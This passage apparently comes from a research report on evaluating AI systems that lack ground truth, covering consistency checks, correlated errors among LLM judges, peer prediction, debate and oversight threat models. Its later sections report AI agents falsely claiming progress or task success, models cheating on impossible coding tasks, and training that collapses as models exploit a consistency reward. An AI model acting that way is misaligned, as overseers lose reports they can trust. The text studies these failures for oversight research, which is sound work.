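If no such combination exists, no other test of the same answers can show that they break those rules. Andrews points out that the answers can still be terrible forecasts. Someone who gives a 99% chance of snow in Singapore tomorrow and a 1% chance of no snow is consistent.

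### Chess, forecasts and bail

The founding study of this approach for AI is *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, in which Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how people could find mistakes in systems better than themselves. They proposed looking for questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers.

The first test used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, because only pawns have a fixed direction, so the rating should stay the same. On 200,000 such positions, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. Ratings should also barely change after the program plays its recommended move, but in 0.2% of 400,000 positions they changed by more than 0.25. In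 one case, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to zero after the recommended move.

These failures were rare, but a program that deliberately searched for them found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations before rating a position removed most failures but not all.

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 questions with 1,220 variants and gave them to two OpenAI models that are now long out of date. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong:

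| What the answers should satisfy | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations on the rewording check. Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Its rate of strong violations fell to 2.9% on the first check but rose to 17.3% on the rewording check, so an evaluator can't assume that a system that passes one check would pass another.

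In one legal test, Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo make bail decisions for 1,560 real suspects, using both their original criminal records and versions changed to be clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail for the original record but granted it for a worse one. People can recognise that as a mistake even if they disagree about who deserves bail.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

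If consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate, a funder could use consistency to compare advisers on ten-year questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten checks on questions whose outcomes they already knew. They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it, then compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score.

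The best check tested whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equaled the chance of both. Across forecasters, violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. For all ten checks together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, respectively.

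These figures are encouraging for a test that needs no outcomes, but they come from a small group of older models. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be better at both tasks. The correlation may not hold among equally strong models, or for a model trained to pass the checks.

Some of the checks are also very easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always says 50% would pass three of them. Working through their list shows that this forecaster would pass seven. The forecaster would fail the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the world could pass that too by treating every basic question as a separate coin toss and calculating the combinations correctly.

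Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, measured how much error consistency checks miss. They created 1,000 small artificial worlds in which the exact probability of every event follows from the information provided. In one world, the correct probability of an event was 69.4%. A system called Jev reported 84% when they asked in one format and 97% in another. Those reports are 13 percentage points apart, so their average error had to be at least 6.5 points, but it was about 21. Across four systems, disagreement between the two formats revealed only 11% to 52% of the average error.

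Chen and Li also found that a more accurate system can be less consistent. Another system, Kev, had a lower overall error than Jev when they asked for a full set of probabilities. But when they asked separately about an event and its opposite, the sum of Kev's two probabilities differed from 100% by an average of 51 percentage points, compared with 9 for Jev.

### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

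Removing a contradiction between forecasts may not help, as *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose an adviser gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, and the smallest correction is to set both probabilities to 45%. If the right probabilities are 40% and 30%, this improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was correct. The total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025, and this kind of correction can never increase it, but someone who needed only the first forecast now has a less accurate one.

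Paleka and colleagues tried to improve forecasts by adjusting the answers to related questions until nobody could profit from betting against them. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported better results with a method that also uses the forecaster's reasoning. They started with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that could search the news. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, along with the reasons for each, and revise the forecasts together. On 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, the Brier score improved by 9.3% and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. When they left out the reasons, the Brier score improved by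 only 2.7%.

Their comparisons also show why a repair shouldn't be judged by consistency alone. A language model without the special training removed every contradiction from the forecasts, but the revised forecasts had a Brier score 4% worse than the originals.

### Training a system to agree with itself

Developers sometimes use consistency as a reward because they can measure it without knowing the right answer. The model attempts a question many times, and the developer rewards whichever answer is most common. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer on 60% of attempts and the right one on 40%, so two attempts match 52% of the time. If training leads the model to give only its most common answer, its consistency rises from 52% to 100% and its accuracy on that question falls from 40% to zero.

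The same training helps on questions where the most common answer is right, so results can look good at first. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that models trained this way can improve and then collapse as they learn to exploit the reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model trained on mathematics that repeatedly put the same wrong answer in the answer box.

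Encouraging the model to vary its answers is only a partial remedy. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging all answers equally can keep the right answer among the model's attempts but cannot make it overtake a more common wrong one.

Agreement can become less informative even without such training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned first. An evaluator who repeats a question and gets the same answer each time may therefore be seeing a repeated mistake.

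### Condorcet's jury

An evaluator might instead ask several different systems and take the majority answer. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed why this can work. Suppose each member of a jury is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any one equally good member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each member is right less than half the time, a larger jury does worse:

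| Independent judges | Majority is right, if each judge is right 70% of the time | Majority is right, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

The improvement in the middle column depends on the judges making mistakes independently. If every judge gets the same 30% of cases wrong and the rest right, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many judges there are. An evaluator therefore can't infer much from the number of votes without knowing how often the judges make the same mistakes.

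A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough adjustment. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, their *effective number* is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much from chance errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.6, it is

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4 ≈ 1.6

Ten judges would count as ten independent judges if the correlation between them were zero, and as one if it were 1. Adding judges with the same correlation, ρ, cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a million judges would count as fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

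### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are likely to be correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this with more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

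Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They had models mark each other's answers without an answer key, and all nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a smaller model from its own family and 67% for a model from another family, although the smaller model had done worse on a multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen when a judge shares a model's mistake and so marks it as correct.

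*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) calculated how such correlations affect a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

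Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 items, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that unanimous verdicts from independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Larger panels have done little better on this measure. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found an effective number of only 2.0 to 2.2 for 32 judges when it measured whether each judge picked one right answer. When it measured how well the panel reproduced the range of human opinion, the same 32 models were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people. An effective number therefore applies only to the task and kind of error it was measured on.

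Panels can still help. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than every individual judge. Li and colleagues improved small panels by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges, whose judgments largely duplicated those of others, with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. But a majority vote can be less accurate than the panel's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but an evaluator without the answers wouldn't know which one to believe. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

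### When every model fails at once

The average correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often all the judges are wrong at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and every pair is uncorrelated. If the three are fully independent, they are all wrong in one case in eight. If the number of wrong judges is always odd, with all four possible patterns equally likely, they are all wrong in one case in four. If the number is always even, they are never all wrong.

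Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations between models predicted 2.1%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate for such problems could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on problems that all of them get wrong.

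Choosing models from different companies may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both do so is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Making two models more accurate can reduce their shared errors more than making their errors less correlated. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, so both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate instead lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using a simple program that read each model's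 verdict from its internal activity. Same-family pairs both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and different-family pairs only slightly fewer, at 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, the rate was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

All of these calculations need right answers, which the evaluator lacks. Gorbett and colleagues partly get around this problem by combining agreement with consistency. They ask two models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. Suppose they both accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of these they also both accept the true one. The evaluator can prove those 6 shared errors without knowing any arithmetic. In the other 4, at least one model has accepted the false claim and rejected the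 true one, and if both have, their answers look like correct ones.

This method gives a minimum rate of shared error, but the true rate can be much higher. A model trained to answer such pairs consistently will rarely accept both claims, so nearly all its remaining errors will be reversals.

### Rewarding honest answers without knowing the truth

Economists have designed ways to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. In *peer prediction*, the evaluator scores each answer by how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose two reviewers read a research proposal. The evaluator knows that if one finds it promising, there is an 80% chance that the other will too, and that if one finds it weak, there is a 30% chance that the other will find it promising. The evaluator turns the first reviewer's report into a forecast of the second's and gives that forecast a Brier score, where lower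 is better.

If the first reviewer finds the proposal promising and says so, the forecast is 80%. When the second reviewer is honest, the expected score is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

If the first reviewer lied and called it weak, the forecast would become 30% and the expected score would be 0.41. A reviewer who expects the other to be honest therefore does better by being honest too.

But both reviewers could agree to call every proposal promising. The forecast would always be 80%, the other reviewer would always report "promising", and each would score 0.04, better than either could expect from honesty. More elaborate versions are designed to reduce the gain from colluding. The simple version also requires the evaluator to know the 80% and 30% figures in advance.

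*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested peer prediction on language models. Three models from the Llama 3.1 family answered questions, and a much weaker model from another company served as the expert. Peer prediction scores rose with accuracy across subjects, and the larger models scored higher on average across 85 subjects. This is promising because the expert was weaker than the models it helped to assess. But the models were from 2024, and the test used size as one of its measures of quality.

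The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the evaluator to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of researchers call a proposal promising but the average prediction was 20%, "promising" scores ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41 and "not promising" scores ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers.

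The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who finds the proposal promising will usually expect more people to agree than a critic would, and so expects their own honest answer to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that honesty gives the best expected score if everyone else is honest, the group is large enough, and people start from the same background beliefs.

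*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts this score to train language models not to tell users what they want to hear. It notes that the required group size depends on beliefs the evaluator can't observe. The advantage of honesty also shrinks towards zero if everyone already knows how common each answer is, or if people give the same answer for different reasons.

Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring* in 2021. Forecasters earn more for accurately predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. If the two groups can't communicate, that median is the forecasters' best guide to the truth. In an experiment on questions that soon had answers, forecasters with this incentive were about as accurate as those rewarded based on the actual outcomes.

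A research funder could use reciprocal scoring for ten-year questions, but this gives forecasters a reason to leave out anything the other group doesn't know. If an adviser has noticed a flaw in a popular research direction and expects the other group to miss it, she will score better by ignoring the flaw. Copies of a single AI model would be especially poor choices for the two groups, because each could predict the other's mistakes by making the same ones.

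## Can people judge AI work that they could not do themselves?

People can often judge work they couldn't have done when they can check the result for themselves. A diner can recognise a good meal without being able to cook it, and a passenger can tell that a plane has landed safely without being able to fly. But someone who receives a safety argument or a ranking of research directions from an AI system has only the document to go on, and may have less expertise in the subject than the system.

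### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an *output*, by reading it and looking for mistakes, and judging the *process* that produced it. Most patients can't check a blood test, for example, but they have reason to trust a laboratory that has correctly analysed thousands of samples with known contents.

The research funder could judge both its AI adviser's ranking of research directions and the process that produced it. Its experts could read the ranking and look for weak reasoning. To test the process, the funder could have the adviser rank old proposals whose results it doesn't know, or change the applicants' names and see whether the ranking changes. It could also ask how the developer trained the adviser. If the developer rewarded rankings that experts liked, approval from the funder's own experts is weaker evidence that the ranking is right.

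Evidence of how well a process has worked applies to new work only if the new work resembles the old. For example, a laboratory that measures blood sugar accurately may still be bad at detecting a rare virus.

Some research tasks are easy to judge because they produce a number. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) uses Carlsmith's name for them, "number-go-up" tasks. One example is making a model more resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its safety training. Anyone can measure the result, so people can delegate such a task even to an AI system they don't trust, but they still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

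AI systems can be much better at improving a given measure of success than at choosing which measure to improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

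### Why physics has a better record than philosophy

Carlsmith contrasts fields such as physics and engineering, where people have a good record of evaluating work, with philosophy and futurism, where their record is weaker. This could be true even if physicists were no better judges than philosophers, because an experiment may contradict a physicist's mistake, or an engineer who relies on the mistake may build a machine that doesn't work. Physicists also learn from these failures which kinds of argument to distrust.

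Bowkis and colleagues note that this correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In 2015, a large group of researchers reported the results of repeating 100 published psychology studies. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. Expert reviewers had approved the original papers, and it took new experiments to cast doubt on them.

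Philosophers have even fewer ways to check their work. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) describes *conceptual reasoning* as roughly what people need for problems where they can't run an experiment or write a proof. Philosophers can still find a contradiction or a missing step in each other's arguments. But if an argument is valid and they disagree about a premise, they may have no way to settle the disagreement. Futurists eventually see what happens, but often too late to improve their judgement.

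The good record of physics also comes from the work of the whole field over decades. A funder who asks a panel of physicists to assess a new theory gets their opinion before the later experiments that might correct it.

### What METR found on hard-to-score tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported on METR's latest tests, which included tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

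However, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is compatible with the first result if a model can clear the bar without being useful to METR, just as a job applicant can write a competent plan that the employer would never carry out.

The more designs the staff scored, the stronger the evidence from finding no useful ones. If they had scored 20 independent designs, for example, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as about 14%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

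METR's staff can judge well whether an evaluation design is useful to them, since that depends partly on what METR needs. They are less able to tell from reading the design whether the evaluation would detect a dangerous ability. To find out, they could build the evaluation and try it on systems known to have the ability and on others known to lack it.

METR concludes that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR can calculate a time horizon for coding because each task has a pass mark and a human completion time. Ratings of designs depend on the raters, whose standards may rise as they see better work, so a real improvement could look like a plateau.

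### Marking philosophical arguments

*Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* (LMCA) is an attempt to measure conceptual reasoning. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, describes it as a collection of more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, created by the nonprofit Redwood Research. Experts and AI models both score each argument, and the benchmark compares the models’ scores with the experts’. In September, METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tests of Claude Opus 5.5, to help assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic.

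A model therefore does well on LMCA by agreeing with the experts. This is a sensible measure for a model that is clearly worse than the experts, because most of its disagreements will probably be mistakes. The measure becomes less informative as the model approaches their level.

Suppose three experts give an argument 60, 70 and 80 points out of 100. The first and third are each 15 points from the average of the other two, and the second matches it, so the experts differ from one another by 10 points on average by this measure. A model that gives the argument 70 points matches the average of all three. It could do this by predicting what experts usually think, without detecting anything they missed. If the argument has a fatal flaw that all three experts overlooked, a model that detects the flaw and gives 10 points will be 60 points from their average and look like a worse judge than any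 of them.

The experts could read the model's reasons and then score the argument again. This would give the model credit for pointing out a real flaw, but also for persuading the experts of one that doesn't exist.

### How much does fast progress on these tasks show?

Todd argues that people who expect AI to stay weak at hard-to-verify tasks are confusing worse performance with slow improvement. LMCA scores have risen steadily, and if the trend since 2023 continued, they would match those of human experts in the first half of 2028. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks.

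Todd's other examples include a benchmark of research taste, in which a model designs experiments to answer questions such as how best to train another model for a specific task. A model with better taste gets the same result with less computing power. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-written passages to passages by famous authors more than half the time.

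Todd also gives reasons to expect such progress. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to verify, though they take longer. Skills that models learn on easily checked tasks also carry over to others.

These examples are good evidence that AI can improve even where a computer cannot mark the answer immediately. They are weaker evidence about tasks that people systematically misjudge, because the research-taste benchmark ends in a measured result and readers are the best judges of which passages they enjoy. Bowkis and colleagues similarly classify writing as a fuzzy task that people can supervise reliably.

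LMCA comes closest to the difficult case, but its trend shows models increasingly agreeing with experts, which does not establish that the experts are right. If the trend continues to 2028, models will match expert judgement, including any mistakes the experts share. That would still be very useful for many purposes, since a funder could consult an expert-level judge at any time.

Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics. This is consistent with Todd's view, because progress in other areas can be fast without accelerating. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

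### Testing judges when only the experimenter knows the answer

If people can't reliably judge some AI work unaided, they might do better with help from other AI systems. To find out whether such help works, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. They can get them in several ways:

- They can hide information from the judge, such as the text that a question is about.
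- They can recruit judges without specialist knowledge and use experts' answers as the key. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this for tasks that are easy for specialists to supervise and hard for everyone else.
- They can plant errors in a piece of work and count how many the judge finds.
- They can use research projects that finished after the AI system's training data ends, so that the result is known but the system hasn't seen it.

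Akbir Khan and colleagues used the first method in 2024 to test *debate*. Each question was about a long story and had one right and one wrong answer. Two AI models that could read the story argued for different answers, and a judge who couldn't read it chose an answer. The judge could see which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

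This is a large improvement, but the judges lacked information rather than ability. They could also rely on the verified quotations, which have no equivalent in a dispute about a philosophical premise. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models to judge stronger ones on several kinds of task. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate led to better results than letting the judge answer alone. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed. Debate works only if it is easier to expose a false argument than to make one convincing, and that may depend on the subject.

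Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested *critique* by AI models in 2024, partly on computer code into which people had inserted bugs. Models trained to write critiques caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

In *weak-to-strong* experiments, a weak AI model plays the part of the human supervisor. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023. They trained a strong model on a weak model's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

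performance gap recovered = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

For example, suppose the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 72% after learning from the weak model, it has recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points, or 60% of the gap. With the paper's best method, GPT-4 trained by a model at about GPT-2's level came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the strong model usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

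These experiments used models that are long out of date, so their designs are more useful than their exact figures. The weak-to-strong result also depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. A strong model can ignore scattered errors, but it may learn a mistake that people make consistently.

### A judge that could see everything except the result

Help with judging may not be enough if the judge can't see the evidence. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an AI agent that repeatedly edited a website's sign-up pages to get more visitors to sign up. The visitors were simulated, and a program calculated their chance of signing up from page features such as size, text length and number of steps. Park and Choi kept this program on a separate network and confirmed before each run that the agent couldn't reach it.

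The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 rounds. In 56% of them, sign-ups stayed the same or fell. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change:

| Who decided | What the decision was based on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its own report | Accepted every change, and later changes cost 19% of the best performance it had reached |
| A stronger AI model | The agent's summary, the full pages, the exact edits and its own past verdicts | 44% of the changes it accepted had reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements |
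| A measuring program | The number of simulated sign-ups | Accepted only changes that increased sign-ups |

The 44% is the share of accepted changes that were harmful, not the share of harmful changes that the judge accepted. The judge had instructions to demand evidence and reject changes by default, and even a warning that attractive additions could make a page larger and reduce sign-ups.

On a second task, where success could be confirmed from the files, the same judge accepted no false improvements. Park and Choi conclude that the judge needs access to the result, and that a better judge without it would not be enough. They also tried telling the agent only whether a change had been accepted, without the sign-up numbers. Sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers, so most of the benefit seemed to come from rejecting bad changes.

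Their conclusion goes a little further than their experiment. The simulated visitors responded only to features of the pages, which the judge could read, so with the simulator's formula it could have calculated the number of sign-ups. It lacked knowledge of how visitors behave, which a better judge might have. Nobody has a formula for real visitors, though, and the surest way to learn how they behave is to measure it. The study was also a small pilot that tested a single agent.

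Other studies that Park and Choi review suggest that access to the evidence matters but isn't always enough. In one study of coding tasks, an AI judge was very good at spotting agents that cheated, and hidden tests added little. In another, agents confidently claimed success on tasks they had failed, and no combination of five judges and five sets of instructions reliably caught these false claims, even though a program could check the tasks.

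The funder's adviser resembles the first website task. Its report on research directions can be clear, well argued and complete, but a direction's success depends on events outside the report.

### How convincing mistakes could add up

Bowkis and colleagues argue that these problems could lead a developer to release a dangerous AI system in the belief that it is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to research whether the next is safe:

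1. Before releasing a new system, the developer needs an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the chance that the system is covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. This requires judgements that people systematically get wrong, such as how much an experiment on a weaker system shows about the new one.
3. AI researchers trained on human approval will make mistakes that people tend not to notice.
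4. Mistakes in different studies are related, so an assessor who treats the studies as independent will be overconfident.
5. The developer releases the system, and it may then be too late to correct the mistake.

Carlsmith's view that much alignment work resembles ordinary science partly answers the second step, but it does not settle how far results from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Researchers could divide that question into smaller ones. As Bowkis and colleagues say, this helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and nobody yet knows how often that is true.

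The third step is partly a selection effect. Suppose an AI researcher makes 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 80 of them. If the developer trains it until it no longer makes those 80, only 20 remain, which is an improvement. But reviewers now catch none of its mistakes and may conclude that there aren't any. Training could also increase the number of hidden mistakes if reviewers reward confident wrong answers over admissions of uncertainty.

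Bowkis and colleagues add that some mistakes may escape notice because no human would make them. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. People also have less time to check each study if AI systems produce many more of them. Eventually, the arguments may be too unfamiliar for anyone to follow.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current systems already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of attempts. But the testers knew that the tasks were impossible and could catch every false success, so the results don't show that such errors get past careful reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present.

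A reply to the third step is that people can test AI researchers in ways they can't test human ones. They can run the same AI researcher thousands of times on problems with known answers and find out which kinds of mistake its reviewers miss. People are again judging the process, so this approach depends on whether those problems resemble the ones whose answers are unknown.

Putting numbers on the earlier example of ten studies that all rest on one theory shows how much the fourth step matters. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 10% chance that a new system has a hidden goal, then reads the ten studies and finds them all reassuring. Each study would have a 20% chance of missing a hidden goal if the system had one, and would always be reassuring if it didn't. If the assessor treats the studies as independent, the chance that all ten would miss a hidden goal is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million,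 and the assessor's estimate of the chance that the system has one falls to about one in 90 million.

Now suppose that the theory they share has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong they will all miss the goal. The assessor's suspicion should then be about

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.55%

or one in 180. The first figure was too optimistic by a factor of almost 500,000, although no individual study made a mistake in its own terms. Another hundred studies based on the same theory would barely change the result.

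This step of the argument is sound, but an assessor who knows about the shared theory can avoid the error by doing the second calculation. The danger comes from shared assumptions that nobody has noticed. Relying on a few key studies would make these assumptions easier to find, but someone has to choose the studies, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI system choosing them would need the same trust. They propose having AI systems condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another system can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to check, though a mistake that runs through the original research could survive in the condensed version.

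The last step is more serious if the plan runs for many generations. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 18%. The first mistake could also make later ones more likely, because the dangerous system would help assess its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues show how the plan could fail but don't estimate how likely that is. Human researchers also share assumptions and overlook mistakes, so the case against automation depends on whether AI systems add more hidden errors than they help to remove. An experiment they propose could provide evidence on this. One team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. If the second team missed many of the errors, that would directly support the third step.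 If it found nearly all of them, developers would have some reason for confidence, though mainly about the kinds of errors the first team had thought to hide.

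## How do deployed AI systems break the assumptions behind these criteria?

A hospital that tests its X-ray program on 2,000 films learns how the program performed on those films at that time. To conclude anything about next year, it has to assume that the program and the patients will stay much the same, and that a good score will still indicate good medical care. Such assumptions are usually safe for a program that sorts lists, but they often fail for AI systems, which companies update remotely and which may retain information from past work, act on real computers and work in teams with copies of themselves.

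### The system stays fixed

The rule of three, Hoeffding's inequality and PAC learning all assume that the system people use is the one that evaluators tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether this holds over a year. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the companies behind the models had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the route Facchini had used to access it. The fourth still had the same name, but the advantage it gave founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

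New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. After a year, none of Facchini's four results accurately described a model still available through the same route. But every model in every round favoured founders from elite universities. An evaluator may therefore be able to make a lasting claim about the direction of a bias that many models share, but not about its size in one of them.

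Buyers often can't tell that a model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it now serves is the one it tested. DeepSeek, for example, has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. Companies can also alter a system's behaviour by changing its hidden instructions, safety filters or search tools, without changing the model itself.

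A simple check is to send the same requests to the old and new versions and count how often they decide differently. *RADE* (2026) defines this rate as

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

where g(x) is the type of response to request x, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 stored questions to both versions of its AI medical assistant, and they differ on 40. D is then 4%, and the staff can review those 40 to see whether the changes are improvements. If both versions answer a question but the new one recommends ten times the dose, D doesn't count this as a difference, so the clinic also has to check the answers themselves.

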